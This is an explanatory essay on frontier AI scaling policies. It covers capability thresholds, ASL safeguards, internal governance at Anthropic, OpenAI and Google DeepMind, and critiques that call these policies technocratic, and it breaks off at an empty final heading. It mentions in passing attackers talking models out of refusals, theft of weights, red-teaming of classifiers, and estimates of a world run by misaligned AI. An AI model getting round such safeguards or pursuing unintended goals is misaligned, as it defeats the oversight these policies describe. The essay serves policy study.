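# Responsible scaling policies and the charge of technocratic safety thinking

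## How scaling policies work, and what it means to call safety thinking technocratic

A scaling policy is a public document in which an AI developer names dangerous capabilities its future models might have, describes how it will test for them, and commits to protective measures before it trains or releases a model that has them. "Scaling" means making models more capable, chiefly by training them with more computing power. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls its document a Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. These policies cover catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic, and mostly leave everyday harms like fraud or hateful content to other rules.

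People who follow AI disagree about what the policies show. Some cite them as proof that the companies build rules and oversight and do not only look for technical fixes. Others think the policies reduce safety to what tests can measure and let companies grade their own models. Another criticism is that the policies fall short of the ordinary risk management practised in other dangerous industries. Judging between these views requires some knowledge of what a policy contains and what the critics mean by words like "solutionism" and "technocracy".

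### Origins and spread

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, developed the idea in 2023, when it was still called ARC Evals. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, a web page published that September, lists five things a good policy should contain: limits (the observations that would indicate further scaling is unsafe), protections, procedures for evaluation, a planned response, and accountability. METR's staff hoped the idea would appeal to people who disagreed about the danger. If the tests work, a company that promises to stop only when they find a dangerous ability will stop if the worry is justified and otherwise carry on. The staff also wrote that voluntary commitments would not be enough to contain the risks and that the policies were not intended to replace regulation. They revised that passage a month later, after some readers worried that it would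 be taken to mean the opposite.

Anthropic published the first policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, when sixteen companies at a summit in Seoul promised to write similar policies. By December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The number had more than doubled within the year, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) in *International AI Safety Report*. METR's index of the policies, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, still listed none for six companies that had agreed to the Seoul commitments at the summit or later, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

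The twelve documents differ in what they cover. METR found capability thresholds in nine of them and conditions for halting development in eight. A capability threshold is a level of a dangerous ability that calls for stronger protection. Cohere's framework focuses more on insecure code and discriminatory outputs than on mass casualties.

Governments have since adopted the format. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish such a framework and follow it (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2026). New York has passed a similar law, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to write a framework. As compliance deadlines approached, five large developers published or updated fuller frameworks (Future of Life Institute, *AI Safety Index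 Summer 2026*). The frameworks began as voluntary promises and are now partly a legal duty, though the companies still write the contents.

### The if-then commitment

The core of a scaling policy is an if-then commitment. If a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays if they are not. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as a filter on its answers or security that stops thieves from copying its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, presents the format as a compromise in his primer *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Two people can disagree about whether a model will ever be able to guide a novice through making a weapon and still agree on what should happen if one can.

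The early policies differed in how firmly they tied dangerous capabilities to specific responses. OpenAI's first framework graded models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk. The company could release a model only if it scored medium or below with safeguards applied, and could go on developing it only if it scored high or below. Google DeepMind's first framework also named dangerous capability levels and listed possible safeguards, but, as the Carnegie Endowment primer points out, it left the company to decide case by case which safeguards to apply at each level.

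A capability threshold also differs from a risk threshold, the limit on the probability and severity of harm that regulators use in nuclear power and aviation. A capability threshold marks what a model can do, but the likelihood of harm also depends on factors such as who has access to the model, what they want, and how good the safeguards are.

### One commitment from start to finish

The biological weapons commitment in version 2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) makes a good specimen, because the company spelled out every part of it. (Anthropic has since rewritten the policy; version 3 dates from February 2026.)

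A scaling policy begins with a threat. Making and releasing a biological weapon takes expertise, which limits how many people can try, but a model might stand in for an expert adviser. Anthropic was concerned that such a model could greatly increase the number of people able to do this kind of damage, and it saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve at the same pace. The formal category is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, but the company started its testing with biology. It chose which threats to cover based on commissioned research, talks with specialists and forecasters, exchanges with other companies, and internal discussion. It put cyberattacks on a watch list without setting a threshold, and left out persuasion, which it said nobody understood well enough yet.

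A model crosses the capability threshold when it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. The test is how much further would-be attackers with money, up to a year of time and no specialised training would get with full access to the model than with what was on the internet in 2023. Anthropic admitted in footnotes that this comparison is hard to make in practice and that it was unsure where exactly to draw the line. It kept a more specific list of worrying abilities, which it treated as sensitive and planned to share only with bodies such as government AI safety institutes, so the public cannot see the working definition behind the threshold.

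Other companies set different thresholds. In the policy versions that METR compared in 2025, OpenAI measured a novice's gain against the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind asked whether the model adds expected harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. All three companies have much the same attacker in mind, but they use different baselines and measure different quantities.

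Testing has two stages. Anthropic first asks whether a model is notably more capable than the last one it examined in full. The answer is yes if the new model performs as though the company had trained the old one with four times the computing power (the policy's term is "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as more chips), or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and prompting have piled up since. If neither holds, testing can stop there. Otherwise a full assessment follows, in which staff must

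- map the plausible routes from the model to a catastrophe;
- run tests that give strong evidence of missing skills;
- try hard to draw out the model's best performance, using versions without safety training, since an attacker might steal the weights or talk the model out of its refusals;
- and estimate informally how much better the model might do before the next round.

None of these tests directly measures how much a model would help someone make a weapon. The ideal experiment, as the Carnegie Endowment primer describes it, would give determined amateurs a laboratory and a model, tell them to produce and release a pathogen, and compare their success with that of a control group. Nobody can run that experiment. Having volunteers do similar laboratory work on a harmless organism is a tolerable approximation, but it is slow and expensive. Most testing in 2024 used a cheaper method, asking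 models questions about biology and chemistry. These questions are deliberately easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is very unlikely to be a competent weapons adviser, but passing them doesn't show that a model is one.

Anthropic's rule for interpreting the results fits this asymmetry. Staff must show that the model is well short of the threshold, and if they cannot, the company acts as though the model had crossed it. This is how Anthropic's stronger safeguards came into force in 2025 without proof that a model had the ability in question.

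Those safeguards are called ASL-3. The AI Safety Levels are numbered sets of protective measures, loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Version 1 also applied the label to models, but since version 2 it has referred only to the safeguards. Each level has a deployment standard to guard against misuse by people with access to the model, and a security standard to guard against theft of the weights. In October 2024 all of Anthropic's models were covered by ASL-2, which includes training models to refuse harmful requests and enough security to stop most opportunistic intruders. A model that crosses the CBRN threshold must meet both the deployment and security standards of ASL-3.

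The ASL-3 deployment standard has seven criteria. One calls for layered defences, so that a misuse attempt that gets past one barrier meets another. Another calls for red-teaming, in which testers with realistic resources play the attacker and should be highly unlikely to get seriously dangerous help from the system consistently. Anthropic set no pass mark for this exercise, such as hours of effort or a success rate. The remaining criteria include monitoring, quick repair of any breach, and vetting of trusted users who may receive a less restricted version. The ASL-3 security standard requires the company to be highly protected against criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and most of its own insiders. It does not cover government hackers who single out Anthropic, or the ten or so private groups with comparable means. Anthropic expected to need roughly 5 to 10 per cent of its employees to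 meet the security standard.

Anthropic staff write a report arguing that a model is below the threshold or that its safeguards suffice. The report goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee whose job is to make the policy work. These two make what Anthropic calls the ultimate determination. If they choose to go ahead, then before acting they share the decision and the report with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company describes as an external body. The policy doesn't require either body to approve the release, although the board must approve changes to the policy itself. Comments from outside experts generally help improve the next round of assessment, though for high-stakes matters the two executives would "likely" seek them beforehand.

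Last, a model may be ready before its safeguards are, and the policy sets out escalating responses for this case. The two executives can approve interim measures that give the same assurance by simpler means, such as blocking answers on certain subjects or routing them to a weaker model. If interim measures are not enough, Anthropic replaces the model with a less capable one or, where the gap is in security, deletes the weights. It also pauses the training of any model of equal or greater ability until the ASL-3 security standard is in place. The company thought the harsher steps "should rarely be necessary."

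Under an exception in a footnote, Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards if a rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without comparable protections. The reasoning is that Anthropic's contribution to the total danger would then be small. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. The original design also included an escape clause of this kind, but METR had attached stricter conditions. A company should first have exhausted the alternatives, and should tell its employees, board and government outright that its scaling was no longer safe.

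### The charge of solutionism

The writer Evgeny Morozov popularised the word "solutionism" with a 2013 book against the urge to fix everything with technology. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019), a paper by computer scientists and social scientists about attempts to build fair algorithms, gives a more exact version. It mainly argues that fairness is a property of whole institutions, such as a court with its judges, rules and defendants, and that software used in the court cannot be fair on its own. The paper uses the term sociotechnical for this approach, which treats a technology and the people and organisations around it as one system. It lists five traps for engineers who forget this, including the solutionism trap, which is the failure to see that "the best solution to a problem may not involve technology".

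Even a careful team can fall into the trap if it starts from a piece of technology, because it may gradually consider more of the surroundings without ever asking whether to build the thing. Selbst and colleagues give the example of software that scores how likely a defendant is to miss a court date, which judges use when deciding whom to detain before trial. An engineer will compare one score with another. Selbst and colleagues advise first comparing the score with policies that make it unnecessary, such as a presumption that people charged with non-violent crimes go home. They add that starting from technology is likely to go wrong when people dispute the goal and its meaning keeps shifting, or when the situation is too complicated to model.

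The same paper describes another trap, formalism, which bears even more directly on thresholds. US employment law has a rule of thumb that a hiring test looks suspect if one group passes at less than 80 per cent of the rate of another. In law, a result below this figure starts a dispute. The employer may reply that the test is relevant to the job and necessary for the business, and the other side may answer that a less discriminatory test would work as well. Researchers turned the 80 per cent rule into a mathematical definition of fairness that leaves out these arguments. Selbst and colleagues warn that people may then regard a problem as solved because they have redefined it as one that a computer can solve.

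Selbst and colleagues were not writing about catastrophic risk, and no scaling policy existed in 2019. In *AI Development for the Public Interest*, Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) applied the five traps to three fields, including AI safety. They credited AI safety researchers with thinking about society as a whole, but found that the field treated the danger of human extinction mostly as a technical problem of matching a machine's objectives to human values. They argued that research fields "claim legitimacy and authority with respect to public problems" by presenting social problems as technically tractable. This paper also predates scaling policies, so anyone who calls a scaling policy technocratic is extending an older criticism and has to support it with the text of the policy.

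The charge of technocratic thinking applies in part to the text of Anthropic's version 2 policy. The policy provides for withdrawing a product, deleting weights and halting training, so its remedies go beyond better filters. It also creates an officer, a channel for anonymous reports of violations, and a duty to tell the US government when a model needs more than ASL-2. But every halt lasts only until the safeguards are ready, and the policy names no capability that the company promises never to build. Anthropic opens the policy with its belief that advanced AI will bring transformative benefits, and the rest sets out the conditions for continuing development. Selbst and colleagues would first ask whether a private company should build such systems at all, but a scaling policy starts after someone has answered that question.

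### The charge of technocracy

The idea of technocracy goes back at least to the early nineteenth century, when the French thinker Henri de Saint-Simon wanted scientists and industrialists to run public affairs. The Californian engineer William Henry Smyth is usually credited with coining the English word in 1919. During the Depression, an American movement of that name proposed putting engineers in charge of the economy. Critics now use the word to mean leaving decisions that involve values and power to experts, on the grounds that the decisions are technical.

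The political scientist Robert Dahl made the best-known objection to technocracy in the 1980s, writing about nuclear weapons. He accepted that specialists understand warheads and delivery systems better than citizens do, but argued that deciding what risks a country should run, and for what ends, also takes moral judgement, in which specialists have no special competence. Version 2 of the Anthropic policy also mixes factual and moral questions. People who know biology and AI can assess whether a model could guide a science graduate through making a pathogen. But it takes moral judgement to decide how much extra chance of a mass-casualty attack is tolerable in exchange for a model that also speeds up medical research. The same two executives settle both questions in a single decision. Anthropic wrote that its required safeguards bring risk down to "acceptable levels" and that it had weighed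 the risks and benefits in designing them. It gave no figure for an acceptable level and did not explain how anyone outside the company had a say in accepting it, although most of the people exposed to a pandemic are not its customers.

Solutionism and technocracy often appear in the same complaint, but they are different faults, and fixing one can leave the other in place. Suppose critics object that a company's only answer to danger is a better filter. The company responds by appointing a safety officer, setting up a review committee, protecting whistleblowers and hiring outside testers. These organisational remedies meet the objection. But if the officer and the committee answer to the chief executive, and the testers report to the committee, the company's own experts still make every judgement about acceptable danger. Conversely, a parliament that holds public hearings and then orders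 every developer to install a particular filter, without considering anything else, has acted democratically but fallen into the solutionism trap.

Self-assessment, where the company that builds a model also judges whether it is dangerous, is a separate problem from technocracy, though critics tend to treat them as one. The technocrats of the 1930s imagined disinterested engineers, whereas the people who approve releases at an AI company have salaries, and usually shares, that depend on releasing models. Moving the decision to an independent agency of specialists would remove much of that conflict of interest, but would still be technocratic if the public could not challenge the agency's decisions.

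There are good reasons to let specialists do the measuring and to keep some details secret. Few outsiders have the equipment, access or knowledge to run the tests, and a full public list of the weapons skills that trigger stronger safeguards could help the people those safeguards are meant to stop. These are much weaker reasons for letting specialists choose how much risk everyone else should bear, because people can debate that without seeing the dangerous details.

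### Four questions

The two charges can be broken down into four questions about the policies, which the following sections address. This set of questions is original to the report, though it draws on Selbst and colleagues and on the older argument about technocracy.

1. How is the problem defined? A policy built on thresholds covers the dangers for which its writers could frame a threshold. In Anthropic's version 2 that meant weapons and the automation of AI research, with cyberattacks waiting and persuasion left out. It matters what the writers omitted, and whether they did so because the danger was small or because it was hard to test for.

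2. Are the remedies only technical? Filters and encryption are technical. Vetting customers, protecting whistleblowers and cancelling a release are not. An organisational remedy on paper counts for less than one that the company has used at some cost to itself.

3. Who decides? The answer has to separate the people who write a report or comment on it from those who can say no. It also has to cover the choice of the threshold, since whoever draws the line has settled much of the matter before any test begins.

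4. Can outsiders contest the decision? Selbst and colleagues give a modest example of what this would take: a defence lawyer who can see how the software reached a score and dispute it before the judge. The nearest thing in Anthropic's version 2 is a review by a third party, roughly once a year, of whether the company followed its own procedures. By the policy's own terms that review concerns "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could find every step in order and have no standing to object that the model should have stayed in the laboratory.

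## The case that the policies show companies building governance

Defenders of scaling policies argue that a company has begun to govern itself once it has written down when it would stop, put someone in charge of enforcing this and published its reasoning, and that lawmakers can then build on its experience. They do not claim that outsiders have much power under the policies. The designers of the policies made this case in 2023, and by 2026 there was some evidence of how it had worked out, most of it from inside Anthropic.

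### The argument of 2023

METR credits Paul Christiano, who founded the research centre it then belonged to, with much of the thinking behind scaling policies, and Holden Karnofsky with helping to frame them. Neither man thought AI companies were ready for what they were building. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), Karnofsky put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI (systems with goals their makers did not intend) between 10 and 90 per cent if the technology arrived fairly soon on the existing path. He wrote that if everyone had shared his views, the world would have stopped making general improvements in AI and building more of the chips most useful for training it, until it was clear how to go further with negligible risk of catastrophe. Christiano also thought a lasting, enforced global pause would reduce the danger more than scaling policies could.

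They promoted a milder measure because few people shared these fears. Karnofsky described several groups who would not support an immediate halt. Some found the danger far-fetched, some expected safety work to keep up with it, and others thought it was real but small enough that staying ahead of rival countries mattered more. An if-then commitment could still appeal to all of them. Karnofsky cared less about the exact conditions, which people could revise later, than about getting people to agree that they needed to prepare for a pause. He added that people who accepted one set of conditions could still believe that other conditions would justify a pause.

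He also doubted that campaigning for an immediate halt would produce the kind he wanted. Some countries might stop while researchers moved to others. A ban might cover large training runs but leave developers free to improve algorithms and stockpile chips, so that progress would be extraordinarily fast once the ban ended. Or the rules might have so many loopholes that only the conscientious obeyed them, leaving AI development to people who worried less. Good regulation would be hard to design, and he wanted someone to make a first attempt, find its faults and try again.

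The voluntary policies were supposed to lead to law. METR expected several companies to adopt policies within months, outsiders to compare and criticise them, and companies to learn which tests and safeguards were practical. Regulators could then draw on tested procedures and hire the people who had run them. METR thought outsiders would probably want higher standards than developers had set for themselves. Karnofsky acknowledged a risk that governments would treat the companies' own rules as sufficient, but thought it was fairly low. He expected industry practice to serve as the minimum if voters wanted strict regulation. Even if they did not, he thought it would help to have conditional pauses in the industry's standards.

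The argument rested on two predictions: that tests would show clearly when a model had become dangerous, and that governments would act on the results. METR itself was unsure of the first, warning that the science was very new and that researchers might not find measures that caught early signs of danger without constant false alarms.

Both men also had ties to Anthropic. Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to its president and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her. Christiano was one of the first five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. These ties are a reason to look for evidence beyond the designers' own confidence, but they do not make the reasoning wrong, since anyone can inspect it.

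### Anthropic's four mechanisms and its verdict on them

Anthropic modelled its policy on METR's framework, as it acknowledged in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*. When it published version 3 in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed four ways it had hoped the policy would make AI safer and assessed each one.

Anthropic meant its policy to work partly as an internal forcing function, because staff who cannot launch a model until certain safeguards are ready will hurry to finish them. Anthropic judged that this had worked. To meet the ASL-3 deployment standard, it built increasingly accurate classifiers, which are programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. It switched on the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 at what it considered a reasonable cost.

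Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) describes the work the policy required across Anthropic. Karnofsky joined the company full time in January 2025 to work on the policy, reporting to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and led the rewrite. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into the company's live systems, keep their running costs low and update them as those systems changed. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers had blocked, ruled on applications for exemptions, and made sure that partners selling the models on other platforms ran the same checks. These people worked in different departments, under different managers, and did not all agree about what was dangerous. The officer took part in the relevant decisions across the company and met the departments regularly. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse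 without something like the policy, though he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

This account comes from an employee defending his own project, and nobody can check how Anthropic would have behaved without the policy. But he also describes failures. Staff disagreed about whether the ASL-3 security standard was meant to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. The company concentrated on a few measures against theft, such as limiting how much data could leave its network, and he worries that it neglected less glamorous security work.

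For the next safety level, the incentive began to backfire. The requirements seemed out of reach, so preparations lost their urgency, and everyone knew that declaring that a model had reached the threshold would oblige Anthropic to pause or slow down. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models fell short, although he does not think the company made any unreasonable calls. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis by the research institute GovAI, lists this perverse incentive among the justifications for rewriting the policy. A forcing function of this kind seems to work when the goal is difficult but achievable, but when the goal is out of reach it gives people a reason to find less danger.

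Anthropic also meant the policy to start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to have better safeguards, and it counted this as a success too. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks, some companies introduced classifiers against biological weapons, and several governments now require developers to publish such documents. It is harder to say how much of this Anthropic caused, because METR was promoting the idea to several companies at once and Google DeepMind's framework appeared in the same month as the promises at the Seoul summit. Karnofsky used to expect companies to compete over the wording of their policies. He now expects committed staff at some companies to do good work in the spirit of a policy, and other companies to come under pressure to match the results that outsiders can see.

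Anthropic also hoped that the thresholds would create agreement about the risks. When a model crossed one, the company would strengthen its own safeguards and use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. Anthropic says this mostly failed because test results were too ambiguous to persuade anyone else. Karnofsky is somewhat more positive, because the policy led the company to publish more and think more carefully about risk. To justify Anthropic's claim that it met the ASL-3 standard, staff had to gather information from across the company into one report, which showed them where their defences were weakest. Later, when someone proposed relaxing a safeguard, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

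Finally, Anthropic had expected that some later safeguards would be too demanding for any single company, and had hoped that by then governments would see the danger and help coordinate. Governments have moved slowly, and Anthropic found that politicians in the United States had turned towards competitiveness and growth. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND which describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. Anthropic responded by separating what it would do on its own from what it recommended for the whole industry, and in doing so dropped its commitment to pause alone.

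The two mechanisms that Anthropic considers successful work within companies or between them. The other two needed people outside the industry to act, and the 2023 argument depended mainly on those. Laws followed, but as Karnofsky acknowledges, they mostly require companies to have a policy of this sort, and none comes close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause. The designers had hoped the policies would lead to strict regulation, but they can now defend with evidence only the narrower claim that the policies make at least one company manage its own risks better.

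### What power each provision gives, and to whom

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, describes this internal governance. Much of the policy concerns Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months to assess the overall danger from its models and explain why it is going ahead.

The Responsible Scaling Officer has the widest duties. This employee approves decisions to develop or release models, checks that major contracts fit the policy and that the work has enough resources, receives reports of violations and decides what unclear passages mean. The officer and the chief executive together approve each Risk Report and any plans that depend on it. If both must agree, the officer can block a release, but the policy does not explain what happens when they disagree. It also does not specify who appoints the officer or who can dismiss them, which matters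 because the officer may have to refuse the chief executive.

The board of directors must approve changes to the policy, as under version 2, but in most cases the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust see a Risk Report only after the two executives have approved it. Both bodies must explicitly approve the report, however, if marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. This is Anthropic's term for the argument that its models add relatively little danger because other companies' models are dangerous anyway. The requirement gives the board and the Trust a veto where one is badly needed, when a company is tempted to release something dangerous because its rivals are doing so. But the executives write the analysis and are the first to judge how much the decision depends on it.

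The Trust has five members with experience in fields such as AI safety and national security, and Anthropic set it up so that they have no financial stake in the company. Its greatest power, which lies outside the scaling policy, is electing directors. Under the design Anthropic announced in 2023, the share of directors it elects grows to a majority within four years.

In April 2026 the company also gave the Trust a larger part in the policy, according to its log of updates (Anthropic, 2026). The Trust can now request an outside review of a Risk Report, must approve the choice of reviewers, and is entitled to regular briefings. Without such a request, Anthropic has to commission a review only when a report covers models that can automate AI research and leaves out information that an outside expert would need to judge it, so the Trust can ask for one much sooner. Reviewers may have no financial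 interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff, and they may publish anything except confidential details. Their findings can embarrass the company, but they cannot stop a release, and a review requested by the Trust may be private.

Anthropic has also improved the channel for reporting violations. Under version 2.2, from May 2025, staff could report anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer and take complaints about the officer's conduct to the board. They can still take complaints about the officer to the board, and they can now choose among several recipients for other complaints, including an executive who does not report to the officer. The company promises to investigate reports, protect those who make them from retaliation and update the board every quarter. If it confirms a violation that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly,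 but it can choose whether to tell the public. It also promises that no agreement with current or former employees will stop them from raising safety concerns in public.

Employees can use a reporting channel only if they know enough to complain. Anthropic gives the full Risk Report to at least 200 employees, and a version with minimal cuts to all staff with regular clearance. Until July 2026, everyone with regular clearance was entitled to the full text. Anthropic said it made the change because the company had grown and some of the information was sensitive.

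The yearly outside review still covers only procedure. Anthropic's own review of its first year, published in October 2024, gives an idea of what such a check can find. Staff had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step, and those in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy called for. Anthropic concluded that these lapses had posed minimal risk at most, and it rewrote the rules to be more flexible. Most companies don't publish such lapses, but missed deadlines are easier to find in this kind of review than bad judgement.

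### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from several parts of the company approves the description of each threat and decides which models the framework covers and whether a model has crossed a threshold. The group also judges whether a model's safeguards are enough, but its findings on safeguards are recommendations that the company's leadership can approve or reject. The group is supposed to make its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

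OpenAI (2025) lets the board's Safety and Security Committee, which sits above the company's leadership, delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. This is a more direct power over ordinary releases than Anthropic's policy gives its board. However, Anthropic's officer helps make the final decision, while OpenAI's advisers can be overruled. OpenAI employees may report violations and ask for a summary of the test results and the advisers' recommendation. The advisers can seek independent opinions but do not have to.

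In May 2026 OpenAI added a separate document for its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, with sections on who is responsible for managing risk and how the company determines that a risk is acceptable. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach.

Google DeepMind relies on committees within Google. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework named several councils that could review and approve the company's response when a model reached a dangerous level of ability. One was an AGI Safety Council, named for artificial general intelligence, which means AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. All three companies give people other than the engineers who build the models a say in these decisions, but none gives an outside body the right to forbid a release.

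### The four questions

Even with the new bodies, the companies still define the problem. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy and the board approves them. OpenAI gives a danger its own threshold only if its staff can measure it, among other conditions. Both companies consult outside experts, but the policies give those experts no recourse if the company rejects their advice.

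The defenders have their best answer to the charge that the remedies are only technical. Reviewing contracts, protecting people who report violations and giving a trust the right to call in reviewers are not technical fixes, and Karnofsky's account of the classifiers shows the officer doing a real job. But the officer's work in that example produced a better filter. The example is good evidence for Karnofsky's claim that a policy can make a company carry out a difficult safety project, though it doesn't show the company deciding that a product should not exist.

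Anthropic's policy now spreads the power to say no a little more widely than version 2 did, because it gives the board and the Trust a special role. OpenAI's board committee can delay a launch. Anthropic must also now explain in each Risk Report whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. This partly answers the charge of technocracy. The same people still make this judgement about values, but the company used to fold it into a technical decision and now states it publicly, so readers can disagree with it.

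Outsiders can contest the decision by reading the reports and criticising them, and a reviewer whom the Trust has approved can do so with access to most of what the company knows. Employees are better placed than anyone else because they can complain to the board. But a member of the public who would bear the consequences of an engineered pandemic has no formal way to object and no right to an answer.

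### The objection that every check belongs to the company

Critics can reply that each of these bodies is part of the company or chosen by it. The officer is an employee, OpenAI's advisers are company leaders, and Anthropic's board picked the first members of the Trust, although the trustees can now elect their successors. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. And since the board can amend the policy, the company can loosen a rule that has become inconvenient.

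A commenter discussing *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, pressed this last point. Anthropic employees had told the commenter more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The commenter argued that people who can change a commitment whenever they like haven't committed to anything.

Karnofsky answers that changing the policy was hard. He began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, and it took him a year of effort to get it through. He also rejects the idea that a policy should be able to constrain a company where nobody cares about safety. He thinks that nobody understands the risks well enough to write rules that strict without writing bad ones, and that staff who find a rule unreasonable will follow its wording but ignore its purpose. The policies depend on people inside the companies who take them seriously and on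 outsiders who compare what different companies publish.

He also gives practical reasons for the limited role of outside reviewers. Anthropic has very little experience with them, and an unreasonable reviewer would be hard to answer in public because the evidence would be secret. Suitable candidates are scarce. Many Anthropic employees are friends with people at safety organisations and could become major donors to them, while government agencies are unlikely to want to comment publicly on a particular company. When version 3 came out, the company had tried a partial review covering one of its four kinds of threat, and a review of its first full Risk Report was under way.

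The year of internal resistance is evidence that the policy was more than publicity. It is weaker evidence of accountability, because the people who had to be persuaded were mostly inside the company and, by Karnofsky's explanation for the shortage of reviewers, few independent people are in a position to check it. The defenders largely accept this. Karnofsky agrees that "we can't leave this up to the companies", and Anthropic's own policy recommends that third parties decide which developers must prove their systems safe and whether the proof is good enough. One defender in the LessWrong discussion went further, writing that the case for scaling policies had always depended heavily on their turning into regulation, and that version 3 relied on transparency instead because regulation had become extremely unlikely.

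## The case that the policies reduce safety to tests and self-judged safeguards

Some researchers who take the sociotechnical view of AI are alarmed that governments have adopted the format of scaling policies, which defenders count as a success. They think the format leaves out much of what makes AI dangerous. They argue that the policies locate danger in a model's abilities and so exclude dangers that nobody can test for before release. For the dangers that remain, the usual remedy is a filter or a security control, and the company's own experts judge both the danger and the remedy. The critics say this makes a political choice about how much risk the public should bear look like an engineering result.

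### Which critics address the policies

Several papers supply parts of this argument. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) examines version 1 of Anthropic's policy. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines what OpenAI's framework obliges anyone to do. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) criticises Google DeepMind's framework by name and cites Anthropic's policy, although its main subject is military AI.

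Other critics address AI safety as a field. *AI safety on whose terms?* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023) called the field's technical agenda inadequate two months before the first scaling policy appeared. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) examined accidents with cars and medical software. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) responded to the *International AI Safety Report*.

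In the Knight Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* (2026), Deirdre Mulligan, Nik Marda and Victor Zhenyi Wang warn that AI risk management is heading towards "technocratic practices that fit the workflows and expertise of powerful entities", chiefly the large AI companies, without reducing harm enough. They write about AI governance in general, including European law and the government institutes that test models, but they cite Karnofsky's primer for the if-then logic they criticise, and they also cite METR's original web page.

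The two camps overlap. Well-known safety researchers, including Victoria Krakovna and David Krueger, helped write *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues), which uses the critics' vocabulary.

### Danger as a property of the model

Mulligan, Marda and Wang distinguish a harm, which has happened to someone, from a hazard, the possibility of future harm. In their view, people using if-then reasoning first declare something a hazard, usually the model, and then work out how it might hurt people. Mulligan, Marda and Wang would start with the harm and look for everything that contributes to it. Their example is Hurricane Katrina, which killed nearly 1,400 people in 2005. People blamed the broken levee, and New Orleans got a $14.5 billion flood control system. But depleted public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to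 the deaths, and a stronger levee doesn't fix either problem.

This description fits the scaling policies only in part. Anthropic's commitment on biological weapons starts from a harm, a mass-casualty attack, and requires staff to map the routes that lead to it. But the critics are right that the threshold and the required safeguards concern only the model and who can access it. An attacker's chances also depend on companies that sell synthetic DNA, laboratories that store pathogens, and health services that might spot an outbreak early.

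A company can answer that it controls its model but not the DNA trade. That is a fair reason for a company to concentrate on the model but a poor one for a government, and the Knight Institute essay is mostly about governments. When the American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, they relied mainly on the industry's standard benchmarks. METR had hoped that regulators would borrow procedures that companies had tried out. The critics worry that regulators will also adopt the companies' view of where danger lies.

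Researchers inside the industry have also criticised this narrowness. In 2024, Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind and her colleagues, whom the essay quotes, wrote that current methods focus on the technology in isolation and neglect "the human factors and systemic structures" that determine whether harm occurs. They suggested dividing safety evaluations among organisations according to who can do each one best.

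Dobbe argues that engineers often mistake the reliability of a component for the safety of a system. An accurate face-recognition program can reliably help someone persecute a minority. Weather forecasts for aviation are sometimes wrong, but flying stays safe because pilots get fresh measurements and train for sudden changes. This argument is a weak objection to capability thresholds, since the tests look for models that are dangerous because they work well. It applies better to the safeguards. A classifier that blocks nearly every dangerous question about pathogens is a reliable component, but its success rate does not measure how likely an attack is.

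### What the tests leave out

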